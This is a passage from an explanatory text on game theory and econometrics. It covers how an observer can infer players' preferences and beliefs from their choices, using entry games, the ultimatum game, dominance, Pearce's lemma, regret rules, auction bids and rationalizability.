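Suppose that calling rather than folding gains Alice one dollar if her hand is better and costs her one dollar if it is worse. Let k be the utility of a dollar to her, which is negative if she wants to lose, and let p be the probability she gives to having the better hand. Her expected utility gain from calling is pk − (1 − p)k = k(2p − 1). If she calls, the observer can infer only that this product is not negative. If p is above one half, k must be zero or more, and if p is below one half, k must be zero or less, so the two explaining sets share only k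 = 0, where she is indifferent. An observer who puts p on the wrong side of one half will therefore conclude that Alice wants the opposite of what she wants, whereas a wrong belief in the entry game leads the observer to misjudge how much the firm values the market.

The entry game avoids this only because we assumed that a rival's entry hurts the firm. An observer could fix the sign of k in the same way by assuming that poker players want money, but whether Alice wants money is the question we are trying to answer.

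### Asking the player, or giving her more options

One reply is that the observer could ask Alice what she believed. An honest answer would be enough, since if she called thinking she was ahead, she was playing for money. But Alice has reasons to mislead. Admitting that she wanted to lose would spoil the gesture, and explaining how she reads Bob would help him beat her next time. Someone with nothing at stake is more likely to answer honestly, so asking works better in an anonymous survey than at a card table or in a competition inquiry.

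Another reply is that the example is too small, but giving Alice more options would make her goal clear only if they were the right options. Suppose she can also raise, which doubles the stakes. Her expected gain from raising is 2k(2p − 1), and both kinds of Alice who would have called now raise instead, so the observer still cannot tell them apart. An option to secretly give Bob some chips would help more, because its effect does not depend on his cards. But once Bob can react to what she does, the observer also has to guess what reaction she expected.

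Manski has an example with a whole range of actions. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Manski imagines proposers with two possible goals and three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. A selfish proposer maximises their own money, and a fair-minded one maximises the product of the two players' payoffs. With 100 dollars to divide, they offer these amounts:

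| chance of acceptance | selfish proposer | fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| one half for an offer of 0, certain from 50 | 25 | 50 |
| none for an offer of 0, certain from 50 | 50 | 50 |
| none for an offer of 0, certain only at 100 | 50 | 67 |

If every proposer is one of the six types in the table, an offer of 25 or 67 would identify both the proposer's goal and belief. But four of them offer an even split, as proposers in experiments often do.

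Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) prove in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* that, given some assumptions, enough variety in the offers can separate a proposer's preferences from their beliefs about the responder's preferences. They assume that a proposer's utility is a weighted sum of both players' gains, and that the proposer thinks the responder's utility has the same form. When an offer is so attractive that the responder is practically certain to accept, the proposer's choice depends almost entirely on their own weights. Once those weights are known, choices involving offers that the responder might refuse can be used to identify the proposer's belief. Ficici and Pfeffer tested their model on 69 people trading coloured chips. It fitted slightly better when it allowed the proposers' beliefs to be wrong, although the difference could be chance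 (p = 0.07). The proof covers all conceivable offers, which no experiment can include, and it would fail if people's utility had a sufficiently different form.

Armstrong looks instead at how Alice reaches her decision. Suppose she calculates her chance of winning partly from a number based on Bob's manner. That number could be an estimate of his cards, but an observer who sees only calls and folds cannot be sure. If the number moves in the right direction each time Bob's cards are revealed, treating it as an estimate is more reasonable, and Alice's goal is then easier to infer. A firm's internal forecasts might serve the same purpose, if the observer can obtain them.

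### Changing something that matters only to the rival

Aguirregabiria's solution is to learn about a firm's beliefs from its behavior, without observing those beliefs directly. The researcher looks for something that affects the rival's costs but not the firm's own profits, such as the rival's wage bill. If the firm behaves differently when this factor changes, its beliefs about the rival must have changed.

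Suppose that the firm's expected gain from entering is 1 when the rival's wages are low, 2.5 when they are moderate and 4 when they are high. Since t stays the same and the rival's entry reduces the firm's gain by 6, q must fall by 0.25 at each step. This is a total fall of 0.5, so q must be at least 0.5 when wages are low, and t = 1 + 6q must lie between 4 and 7. If we knew only the expected gain of 1 at low wages, t could be anywhere from 1 to 7.

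If the researcher does not know that a rival's entry costs 6, they can infer from the data only that the two falls in q were equal, not how large they were. They can still conclude that the firm's beliefs were incorrect if the rival's actual rate of entry fell much more at one step than at the other.

The method works only if the firm pays attention to its rival's costs. A level-1 firm that always expects uniform play would behave identically at all three wages, leaving the researcher with the original problem.

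Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, extend the idea to firms that make repeated decisions and apply it to the early years of fast food in the United Kingdom. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), they found that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming they were unbiased led to substantially underestimating the effect of competition. To recover the beliefs and payoffs in full, they also needed reliable estimates of the beliefs at two values of the rival's variable.

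An observer can also restrict a player's beliefs without choosing a specific one. Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, assume that people in an ultimatum game welcome any change that benefits both players, as long as they gain at least as much as the other player does. They also assume that proposers know this about responders, and so expect that adding the same amount to both payoffs will never make an offer less likely to be accepted. These assumptions are weak, but a proposer can still violate them by choosing inconsistently across games with different sums to divide and different rates of exchange between the players' payoffs. In the experiment, 69 of 83 proposers chose consistently. An observer can therefore construct a ranking of offers for each of them, but the ranking combines what the proposer wanted with how likely the proposer thought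 each offer was to be accepted.

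## Explaining a choice without beliefs: dominance and related rules

An observer who knows nothing about a player's beliefs can still look for preferences that explain the player's action. One approach is to find the preferences that make the action *dominant*, meaning optimal whatever the player believed. Another is to find those that make it *defensible*, meaning optimal under at least one belief. The two approaches can lead to very different conclusions.

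In the entry game, entering is a best response when t, the value of entering alone, is at least 6q, where q is the probability the firm gives to its rival's entry. This holds for some q if t is at least 0, but for every q only if t is at least 6. A firm with t = 2 may therefore have entered sensibly, but an observer who assumes that firms enter only when entering is dominant will conclude that t is at least 6.

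### Every belief or some belief

Each belief has its own explaining set, which contains the preferences that make the action optimal under that belief. A preference that makes the action dominant makes it optimal under every belief, so it belongs to all of these sets. Conversely, a preference that belongs to all of them makes the action optimal whatever the player is certain the opponents will do, so the action is dominant. The explaining set under dominance is therefore the *intersection* of the sets for the different beliefs. The preferences that make the action defensible, meaning optimal under at least one belief, form the *union* of those sets.

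Sarah's choice to split shows how much the intersection and the union can differ. Each possible Sarah is a point whose first coordinate is Split's advantage over Steal if Steven splits, and whose second is its advantage if he steals. The intersection contains the points that are in the explaining set for every belief. These are the points where neither advantage is negative, such as the benevolent Sarah at (1, 1). The union contains every point except those where both advantages are negative, since a Sarah who did better by stealing in both cases would never split. The greedy Sarah, at (−1, 0), and the resentful one, at (1, −1), are in the union but not in the intersection.

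An observer who averages several preferences from the union may also end up with one that doesn't explain the choice. Sarah could have split if her preferences were (1, −3) or (−3, 1), but with their average, (−1, −1), she would always steal. This cannot happen with the intersection, because the average of two preferences that make an action dominant also makes it dominant.

Defensibility is a weak requirement, but it is more informative when the observer has data on many markets. Suppose t varies across 100 markets and the firm enters 40 of them. If each decision was a best response to some belief, the firm entered every market where t was above 6 and none where t was below 0. So t was above 6 in at most 40 markets and was 0 or higher in at least 40. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer derive inequalities of this kind for pairs of firms, without assuming anything about what the firms believed in the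 markets where t lay between the two limits.

### Pearce's lemma

An observer can't test whether an action is defensible by trying every belief, because there are infinitely many. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that in a game with finitely many actions, an action is a best response to some belief if and only if no other action or random mixture of actions strictly dominates it. The observer can therefore check for dominance instead. Yildiz, in lecture notes on game theory, calls this result "Pearce's Lemma". Pearce proved it for two players. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, notes that it extends easily to more players, and proves that it also holds for many games with a continuous range of actions, such as any price between zero and a ceiling.

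Half of the lemma is straightforward. If a mixture gives a higher payoff than the action against every combination of opponents' actions, it also gives a higher expected payoff, whatever probabilities the player assigns to those combinations.

The other half is more surprising, because it guarantees that there is a single belief under which the action does at least as well as every alternative. According to Zimper, Pearce proved it with an argument about zero-sum games. The argument can be pictured as a dispute over an action a, in which a critic proposes a mixture to replace it and a defender proposes a belief about the opponents. The critic tries to maximize the expected gain from switching, and the defender tries to minimize it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the critic can secure the same gain whether the critic proposes first or second.

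Now suppose that no mixture strictly dominates a. If the critic speaks first, the defender can always name a move by the opponents against which the proposed mixture does no better than a. The critic therefore cannot secure a positive gain by speaking first and, by the theorem, cannot do so by speaking last either. So the defender has some belief under which no alternative is better than a, and a is a best response to that belief.

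In the store game, when the observer did not know x, the superstore's payoff without a rival, some belief could explain the shop only if x was at most 14. The lemma lets us find the same limit without considering beliefs. The shop pays 9 if the rival stays out and 2 if it enters. Suppose x is 16, and the firm builds the superstore with probability 0.45 and the kiosk otherwise. This mixture strictly dominates the shop, because its expected payoff is 9.4 if the rival stays out and 2.2 if it enters. A mixture of the two pays more than 2 against an entrant only if the probability of the superstore is below one half. If x is 14 or less, such a mixture pays less than 9 when the rival stays out, so no mixture strictly dominates the shop.

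Without considering mixtures, the observer could not have put a limit on x. The kiosk is worse than the shop if the rival stays out, and the superstore is worse than the shop if the rival enters, so neither dominates the shop, however large x is. The argument with mixtures does not require the firm to randomize. A mixture's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of its parts, so if a mixture of the kiosk and the superstore is better than the shop whatever the rival does, then under any belief about the rival at least one of the two is also better than the shop.

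Beliefs must also allow for uncertainty. If x is 12, neither alternative dominates the shop, yet the shop is not the best response to a rival that is certain to enter or to one that is certain to stay out. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives an example, in a game without random choices, of a choice that is likewise undominated but never a best response.

### Opponents whose choices go together

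When a player has two or more opponents, the lemma holds only if we allow the player to believe that the opponents' choices are *correlated*, so that one opponent's choice is informative about another's. An exercise in Dean's *Homework 1* shows why. We can interpret its payoffs as those of a firm that supplies two manufacturers, each choosing between technical standards A and B. The firm must decide what to make before it knows their choices.

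| the firm makes | both choose A | both choose B | they choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| a part for A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| a part for B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| an adaptable part | x | x | 0 |
| something unrelated | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the firm made the adaptable part, and the observer wants to know x. If the firm was sure that the manufacturers would agree on a standard but had no idea which one, either specialised part had an expected payoff of 5. The adaptable part was then optimal if x was at least 5.

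If the firm instead thought that each manufacturer was tossing its own coin, they had only an even chance of agreeing. The adaptable part was then worth x/2, so x had to be at least 8 for it to match the unrelated product. The firm could also have thought that both manufacturers leaned towards A, which makes agreement more likely but also makes the part for A more attractive. No independent belief can explain choosing the adaptable part if x is below about 7.5. If x is 6, the adaptable part is not strictly dominated, but the firm must have held a correlated belief to choose it.

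Yildiz notes that Bernheim and Pearce originally required beliefs to be independent when they defined rationalizable strategies. This seems too strong for an observer trying to explain a choice. Although the two manufacturers may decide separately, the firm's beliefs about them should be correlated if both are likely to follow the standard a regulator prefers and the firm does not know which standard that is.

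### Worst cases and regrets

Maxmin and minimax regret also require no beliefs. In the entry game, the worst result of entering is t − 6 and the worst result of staying out is 0, so a maxmin firm enters if t is above 6, stays out if t is below 6, and is indifferent if t equals 6.

To find the bound under minimax regret, suppose t is between 0 and 6. If both the firm and its rival enter, the firm ends up 6 − t worse off than if it had stayed out. If both stay out, the firm misses a gain of t. A firm that minimises its maximum regret therefore enters if 6 − t is no greater than t, that is, if t is at least 3.

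| the observer assumes that the action was | values of t that explain entering | values of t that explain staying out |
|---|---|---|
| dominant | 6 or more | 0 or less |
| defensible | 0 or more | 6 or less |
| the maxmin choice | 6 or more | 6 or less |
| the minimax regret choice | 3 or more | 3 or less |

A firm for which entering is dominant would enter even if it were sure that its rival would stay away. Similarly, the benevolent Sarah splits whatever she thinks of Steven, and she may well trust him. Explaining a choice by dominance therefore doesn't imply that the player expected the worst from the opponents. People sometimes think it does, perhaps because dominance and maxmin lead to the same conclusion about t if the firm enters.

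The difference appears when the firm stays out. A maxmin firm with t = 5 stays out because it gives no weight to the chance of having the market to itself, so it behaves as if it were certain that the rival would enter. Staying out is not dominant for this firm, because it would gain 5 by entering if the rival stayed away. Staying out would be dominant only if t were at most 0, because then the firm would gain nothing even from an empty market.

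The regret bound of 3 is the same as the bound for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to enter or stay out. The two bounds always match when the player has two actions and the opponent has two moves, because both rules then compare the possible gain from an action with its possible loss. They can differ in larger games. In the store game, building the shop minimises the firm's maximum regret if x is at most 13, but a firm with a 50-50 belief would build it only if x is at most 11.

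Regret also depends on what else the player could have done. If the kiosk were unavailable, a superstore owner facing an entrant would regret only the 2 that a shop would have earned, instead of the 4 from a kiosk. This makes the superstore more attractive, so the highest x that explains the shop falls from 13 to 11. If x is 12, a regret-minimising firm builds the shop when a kiosk is available and the superstore when it isn't, even though it would not build the kiosk itself. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) uses a similar example to show that no fixed ranking of actions can represent a player who minimises regret. An observer who is mistaken about which options the player had can therefore infer the wrong preference, even if the player would never have taken the option in question.

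Belief-free rules can even explain actions that no belief explains. In the example of Top, Middle and Bottom, no belief could explain Middle, which always paid 0 while the others paid 2 or −1. But Middle has the best worst case, 0 against −1, and the smallest maximum regret, 2 against 3. An observer who has ruled out every belief therefore doesn't have to revise the payoffs. The observer could instead conclude that the player was cautious and did not consider tossing a coin between Top and Bottom, since a maxmin player who considered the coin toss would have preferred it to Middle.

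### A sealed bid of 40

Auctions show how much the rules of a game can affect what an observer learns from dominance. Suppose someone submits a sealed bid of 40 for a painting, and the observer wants to know v, the painting's value to the bidder. The highest bidder wins and pays the highest losing bid in a *second-price auction*, or their own bid in a *first-price auction*.

In the second-price auction, a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If v were 50, a bid of 40 would lose to a rival's bid of 45, and the bidder would miss the chance to buy the painting for 5 less than it was worth to them. If v were 30, the bid would win against a rival's bid of 35, and the bidder would pay 5 too much. A bid of 40 is sure to do at least as well as any other bid only if v is exactly 40, so we can infer the bidder's exact value by assuming they chose a dominant bid.

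Defensibility doesn't narrow down the bidder's value here. A bidder with a value of 100 might have bid 40 because they were sure nobody else would bid above 20, and a bidder with a value of 10 might have bid 40 because they were sure someone would bid 1,000. Both explanations require the bidder to be certain that the highest rival bid would not fall between 40 and their own value. If the bidder thought it could fall anywhere, 40 is again the only value that explains the bid.

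In the first-price auction, the bid of 40 cannot be dominant. If the highest rival bid is 10, anyone who values the painting at more than 11 would do better to bid 11, and anyone else would do better to lose. So no value explains the bid if the observer requires it to be dominant. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer use the weaker requirement and assume that bidders expect every positive bid to have some chance of winning. No bidder will then bid more than the painting is worth to them, but any positive bid below that amount is a best response to some belief. The observer learns only that v is above 40.

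To say more, the observer has to specify a belief. Let G(b) be the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, and let g(b) be its density, which measures how quickly that probability rises with b. A bid of b has an expected payoff of G(b)(v − b), and *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) derives the best response to such a belief. Raising the bid by a small amount increases the chance of winning, which is worth g(b)(v − b) per unit, but it also costs the bidder an extra G(b) per unit, because they pay more whenever they win. At the best bid these are equal, so

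v = b + G(b)/g(b).

Suppose the bidder expects one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 50. Then G(40) is 0.8 and g(40) is 0.02, so v is 40 + 40, or 80. If the bidder instead expects two such rivals bidding independently, G(40) is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and g(40) is 0.032, so v is 40 + 20, or 60. This v is lower because a bidder with more competition bids closer to their value.

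The belief-free rules from the entry game also apply here. A maxmin bidder can avoid any loss by bidding no more than v, so in both auctions the observer learns only that v is at least 40. In the second-price auction, a bidder who minimises regret bids v, because that bid never leaves any regret, so v is 40. In the first-price auction, a bidder who wins with 40 might regret overpaying by almost 40 if the rival bids were close to zero. A bidder who loses to a bid slightly above 40 would regret missing a profit of almost v − 40. The larger of these two possible regrets is smallest when the bid is half of v, so v is 80.

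| the observer assumes | second-price auction | first-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| the bid was dominant | v = 40 | no value of v |
| the bid was defensible, and any positive bid might win | any positive v | v above 40 |
| the bidder used maxmin | v of 40 or more | v of 40 or more |
| the bidder minimised maximum regret | v = 40 | v = 80 |
| the bidder expected one rival, uniform from 0 to 50 | v = 40 | v = 80 |
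| the bidder expected two such rivals | v = 40 | v = 60 |

### Inferring the belief from other bids

The formula for v does not depend on how the bidder formed their belief, but an observer needs an estimate of G to use it. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed how to recover the distribution of values from observed bids and the number of bidders, without assuming a particular form for that distribution. They assume that the bidders are in equilibrium, which implies that each bidder's belief matches how the others actually bid. The observer can then estimate G from the bids.

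If there are n bidders and each bid comes independently from a distribution H with density h, the formula becomes

v = b + H(b)/((n − 1)h(b)).

As *Structural Models of Auctions* explains, everything on the right-hand side can come from bid data. The observer estimates H and h, uses the formula to assign a value to each bid, and then looks at how these values are distributed.

The data can also contradict the equilibrium assumption. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) builds on a result by Guerre and colleagues that the observed bids are consistent with equilibrium if and only if higher bids always imply higher values. Suppose there are two bidders, with 40 per cent of bids spread evenly between 0 and 40 and the other 60 per cent between 40 and 50. The formula assigns a value of 78 to someone who bids 39 but less than 49 to someone who bids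 41. If both bidders had the same correct belief, the one who valued the painting more would not have bid less, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

Passing this test doesn't show that the inferred values are right, because the formula also assumes that bidders are neutral towards risk. A bidder who dislikes risk will bid more to improve their chance of winning. If the utility of a profit is its square root, the term added to the bid halves, so the bidder who bid 40 against one rival has a value of 60 instead of 80. In *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, Campo, Guerre and colleagues estimate bidders' attitudes to risk together with their values, and apply their method to timber sales by the US Forest Service.

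Bidders may also know too little to form a belief about the whole distribution of rivals' bids. Kasberger (2022), in *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty*, cites a survey of auction consultants which found that many bidders in high-stakes auctions struggle to put probabilities on these bids. In one version of Kasberger's model, bidders know only the lowest and highest bids that a rival might make and the average winning bid. They choose the bid that minimises their largest possible shortfall from the best expected payoff, across all distributions that fit those three numbers. The model combines minimax regret with a small amount of correct information about the opponents.

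Kasberger compared this approach with the method of Guerre and colleagues, using data from highway construction auctions in California, where the lowest bid wins. Kasberger estimated the firms' costs from auctions with certain numbers of bidders and predicted the bids in auctions with a different number. Models based on limited information predicted the bids better overall. This is good evidence that a complete and correct belief can be too much to assume even of professional bidders, although it doesn't show that they consciously minimised regret.

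### When to require dominance

An observer can reasonably require dominance when someone has designed the rules to give every participant a dominant action and has explained this to them, as the organiser of a second-price auction might. The observer may still be wrong, since some applicants misreport their preferences to school-assignment systems where truth-telling is dominant.

Checking for dominance can also help the observer predict what the player will do after the player's beliefs change. A firm with t = 7 will enter regardless of what it learns about its rival's plans. This assumes that the rival can't see the firm's decision and react to it, because dominance compares the firm's actions while holding the rival's move fixed.

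Dominance is a strong assumption, because the observer is claiming that the player would have acted the same way under any belief. It may look cautious because the observer does not have to assume anything about what the player believes. If the observer knows only that the firm best responded to some belief, the observer can infer from entry only that t is at least 0. A firm with t = 3 has no dominant action, so an observer who assumes dominance will wrongly infer that t is at least 6 if the firm enters and at most 0 if it stays out.

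In some games, an observer who requires dominance will infer absurd preferences. If a driver in France keeps to the right, the obvious explanation is that she wants to avoid a collision and expects everyone else to keep right too. But this doesn't make keeping right dominant, because she would want to drive on the left if everyone else did. Keeping right would be dominant only if she were willing to do it even against oncoming traffic, so the observer would have to conclude that she doesn't mind a head-on collision.

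## Opponents who reason, and what their preferences add

An observer who requires only that an action be defensible lets the player hold any belief. In the entry game, a firm with t = 1 could sensibly enter only if it thought its rival had at most a one-in-six chance of entering. That belief is implausible if the rival is a large chain that would profit from the market even with a competitor in it. An observer who assumes that the firm expected its rival to reason can reject such beliefs, which may remove some preferences from the explaining set.

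To do this, the observer needs the rival's payoffs. Suppose the rival faces the same table as the firm, with its own value s of entering alone and the same loss of 6 if both enter. Suppose also that each firm knows the other's value.

| rival's value s | what a rational rival might do | values of t that explain entering | values of t that explain staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | stay out | 0 or more | 0 or less |
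| 3 | either | 0 or more | 6 or less |
| 8 | enter | 6 or more | 6 or less |

A rival with s = 8 makes at least 2 by entering, whatever the firm does. A firm that thinks this rival is rational expects it to enter, and so enters only if t is at least 6. A rival with s = −1 would lose money even with the market to itself, so the firm expects to be alone and enters if t is at least 0. A rival with s = 3 should enter only if it expects the firm to stay out. The firm can still hold any belief about what this rival will do, so the bounds are the same as if the observer had assumed nothing about the rival.

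The firm's choice depends on the payoffs it had in mind. If the firm underestimated the chain and thought that s was 3, it may have entered with t = 1, and an observer who uses the true s of 8 will infer a t that is at least 5 too high.

### Rounds of reasoning

The observer can take this further, because the rival may also have thought about the firm. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer define the steps as follows.

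- An action is *level-1 rational* if it is a best response to some belief about the opponents.
- It is *level-2 rational* if it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability only to the opponents' level-1 rational actions.
- It is *level-k rational* if it is a best response to some belief that gives positive probability only to their level-(k − 1) rational actions.

An action that survives every round is rationalizable. By Pearce's lemma, the observer can carry out the rounds by deleting every strictly dominated action, then repeating this in the smaller game that remains. If all the players are rational, know that the others are, know that the others know it, and so on, they will choose only actions that survive. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* credits this result to Bernheim and Pearce.

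In the entry game, nothing changes after the second round. *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Games* (Molinari and Rosen, 2007) discusses a pricing game in which later rounds also matter. For a numerical version, suppose two firms sell similar products at prices between 0 and 20. A firm that charges p when the other charges r sells 24 − 2p + r units. If its cost per unit is c, its most profitable price is 6 + r/4 + c/2.

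An observer sees one firm charge 11 and wants to know its cost. Rearranging the formula gives c = 10 − r/2, where r is the price the firm expected from its rival. If r could be anything from 0 to 20, c could be anything from 0 to 10. Now suppose the firms know each other's costs and the observer knows the rival's cost is 4. The rival's best price is then between 8 and 13, whatever it expects the firm to charge. A level-2 rational firm expects a price in this range, so c is between 3.5 and 6. A level-3 rational firm also takes into account that the rival has ruled out some of the firm's own prices, so c is between about 4.4 and 4.9. Higher levels narrow the range towards 4.625, the cost at which 11 is the firm's price in Nash equilibrium.

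Molinari and Rosen explain this with a theorem by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts about *supermodular games*, in which, roughly, each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. In these games the highest and lowest rationalizable actions are also Nash equilibrium actions, so if there is only one equilibrium, as in the pricing game, repeated reasoning leads to it.

In many other games, repeated reasoning rules out very little. A driver in France can rationally keep left if she expects the others to keep left, and she can expect rational drivers to do so if she thinks they expect the same of her. Her belief is false, but the definition does not require true beliefs. Bernheim argued in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) that rationality alone gives no grounds for discarding any rationalizable strategy and does not oblige anyone to play a Nash equilibrium. An observer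 who wants to use equilibrium therefore needs a further reason to think the players predicted each other correctly, such as long experience of the same roads.

### A set of beliefs or a single belief

Level-k rationality is easy to confuse with the level-k model, in which each level has exactly one belief, but the two can give very different bounds. Suppose the rival's value s is 4. In the level-k model, a level-1 rival thinks the firm is equally likely to enter or stay out. It expects 4 − 3 = 1 from entering, so it enters. A level-2 firm is certain that the rival will enter, so its own entry implies that t is at least 6. A level-2 rational firm knows only that the rival will make a defensible move. Both moves are defensible when s is 4, so the firm's entry implies only that t is at least 0.

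Anyone who is level-3 rational is also level-2 rational, but a level-3 player in the level-k model has a different belief from a level-2 player and may choose a different action. A level-2 player in the model is always level-2 rational, so at level 2 the model never allows a preference that level-2 rationality excludes.

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer assume nothing about how players choose among the beliefs that survive, which makes their results less precise. The level-k model is more precise, but a small change in s can change its result a lot. If s rises from 2.9 to 3.1, a level-1 rival switches from staying out to entering, and the bound on t for a level-2 firm that enters jumps from 0 to 6. To trust either bound, the observer would need to know the rival's value very accurately and be right that the firm believed its level-1 rival expected uniform play.

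### What the rounds are worth in data

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer ask how much an econometrician can learn by assuming some number of rounds of reasoning instead of Nash equilibrium. In their entry game with *complete information*, the two firms know each other's values, but the econometrician knows neither those values nor how much a competitor costs each firm. Level-2 rationality allows the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium if the econometrician includes equilibria in which firms randomise.

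An econometrician learns more by excluding randomising. Suppose both values are positive but smaller than the loss from competition. Under level-2 rationality, both firms may enter, each hoping to be alone, or both may stay out. In a Nash equilibrium without randomising, exactly one enters. This extra restriction comes from assuming that the firms somehow coordinate, since no amount of reasoning about each other's payoffs would produce it.

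In a simulation, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer drew the firms' values from a standard normal distribution and set each firm's loss from competition at 0.5. Assuming equilibrium without randomising confined the two losses to a small region around the truth, while assuming only level-1 rationality gave just a minimum. If the values are independent and the loss is the same for both firms, both enter in about 9.5 per cent of the simulated markets. A loss below 0.5 would make entering dominant for both firms more often than that, so the data rule it out. A loss of 5 would hardly ever make entering dominant, but it also fits the data, because under level-1 rationality any firm with a positive value might have entered in the hope of being alone.

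With *incomplete information*, each firm knows its own value but only the distribution of its rival's. Suppose that both values are drawn independently and uniformly from −2 to 10, and that the firms and the observer know this. A rational rival enters if its value is above 6 (probability 1/3) and stays out if its value is below 0 (probability 1/6). A level-2 rational firm must therefore put the chance of the rival's entry between 1/3 and 5/6. Since entering requires t to be at least 6q, a firm that enters must have a t of at least 2. The next round applies the same limits to the rival, which enters if its value is above 5 and stays out if it is below 2.

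| level of rationality | chance of the rival's entry | values of t that explain entering | values of t that explain staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 or more | 6 or less |
| 2 | 1/3 to 5/6 | 2 or more | 5 or less |
| 3 | 5/12 to 2/3 | 2.5 or more | 4 or less |
| 4 | 1/2 to 5/8 | 3 or more | 3.75 or less |
| every level | 5/9 | 3⅓ or more | 3⅓ or less |

The bounds converge because this game has only one equilibrium. If the values were instead spread between 1 and 5, no firm would ever have a dominant action, so no round of reasoning would eliminate anything. That game has several equilibria, including one in which the firm always enters and its rival never does, and another in which they swap roles. In such games, an econometrician who assumes equilibrium gets tighter bounds but has to find all the equilibria first. Bounds based on rounds of reasoning are easier to compute.

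If firms are level-2 rational, the econometrician can learn the exact loss from competition. Suppose the econometrician observes something that makes the rival almost certain to enter some markets and almost certain to stay out of others. A level-2 rational firm takes this into account, so it enters the first group of markets if t exceeds the loss and the second if t exceeds 0. The econometrician can measure the loss by comparing the two groups. This resembles learning about a firm's beliefs from changes in its rival's wage bill, which failed if the firm ignored its rival's costs. Assuming level-2 rationality rules out that failure. A level-1 rational firm may ignore its rival's situation, and Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show that the econometrician can then learn no more than a lower bound on the loss.

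Even a researcher who knew the payoffs exactly could not be sure how the firms would behave in new circumstances. Aguirregabiria (2008), in *Comment*, points out that when researchers use the estimates to predict the effect of a policy, they still have to allow for every belief that has not been ruled out, so they get a range of predictions.

In first-price auctions, reasoning adds much less. The bid of 40 for the painting already implied a value v above 40, since a rational bidder does not overbid. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, building on work by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, then consider what bidders can conclude from knowing that their rivals will not overbid either.

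Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The worst that a level-2 rational bidder has to fear is a rival who bids their full value. Against such a rival, a bid of v/2 would win with probability v/200 and earn v/2, for an expected profit of v²/400. A bid of b can earn at most v − b, even if it is certain to win. So b can be a best response only if

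v − b ≥ v²/400.

For a bid of 40, this means v is at least 45.1. The third round raises the bound to 45.5, and all further rounds together add less than 0.1. In Nash equilibrium both bidders would bid half their values, and the observer would infer that v is 80.

The rounds limit v only from below. The article's formulas set a maximum bid for each value, which implies a minimum value for each bid, although its introduction describes the rounds as limiting v from above. Low bids are always rationalizable, because a bidder may expect the others to bid very little and may think that they expect low bids too. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer doubt that researchers would want to give up equilibrium in this setting, but their doubt is about how much the bids would reveal. It gives no reason to think that real bidders are in equilibrium.

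### When the observer can also choose the opponents' preferences

In all these examples the observer knew something about the opponents' preferences. If the observer is instead free to choose any preferences for the opponents, as for the observed player, that make everyone's behaviour rational, then the observer gains nothing by assuming that the opponents reason, at least when there is only one observation.

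To prove this, suppose that some preferences make the observed action a best response to some belief. Now let the opponents be indifferent between all outcomes. Each of their actions is then a best response and survives every round of elimination. The player's original belief therefore remains admissible at every level, and the observed action is rationalizable. So the explaining set is exactly the set of preferences that make the action defensible. With two players, this holds even if the observer assumes Nash equilibrium, because randomising exactly as the player expects is a best response for an indifferent opponent.

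Forbidding indifference doesn't solve the problem. In the store game, where a superstore earns 12 without a rival, the shop is a best response only if the firm thinks its rival's entry is likely but not certain. The observer can imagine a rival with ordinary preferences that wants to enter against a kiosk and stay out against a superstore, and is not indifferent in either case. Both of the rival's moves survive every round of elimination, as do all three of the firm's, so the firm can hold whatever belief explains the shop. In the entry game, the observer only has to suppose that s is 3.

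Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, proved a related result for games in which players have private information. An observer can turn any combination of undominated strategies into an equilibrium by applying an increasing transformation to each player's utility, which changes the gaps in utility between outcomes but preserves their ranking. So if the observer knows how the players rank the outcomes but not which risks they would accept, assuming equilibrium rules out only dominated behaviour.

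Independent knowledge of the opponents' preferences narrows the explaining set, and even rough knowledge may be enough. If the observer knows only that s is above 6, a firm that expects its rival to be rational must have a t of at least 6 to enter. If the observer knows only that s is between −2 and 10, that knowledge doesn't help, because s could be 3. The range was the same in the game with incomplete information, but there the firm itself was unsure of s and had to weigh every possible value. Here the firm may have known s exactly, so the observer has to consider each value separately and keep any t that at least one of them allows.

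### The same players in many games

The other remedy is to watch the same players in several games while their preferences stay fixed. In *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, Sprumont (2000) considered an observer who knows nothing about two players' preferences but sees which joint actions they select for every combination of available actions. Sprumont asked when there are preferences for which the selected joint actions are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of each game.

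Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, restates the answer as two conditions.

- *Persistence under contraction*: if the players select a joint action and it is still available after some other actions are removed, they still select it. Moreover, if only one player has a choice and at least one of the original selections is still available, no new selection appears.
- *Persistence under expansion*: if the players select the same joint action in two games, they also select it in the game where each player has all the actions that he or she had in either.

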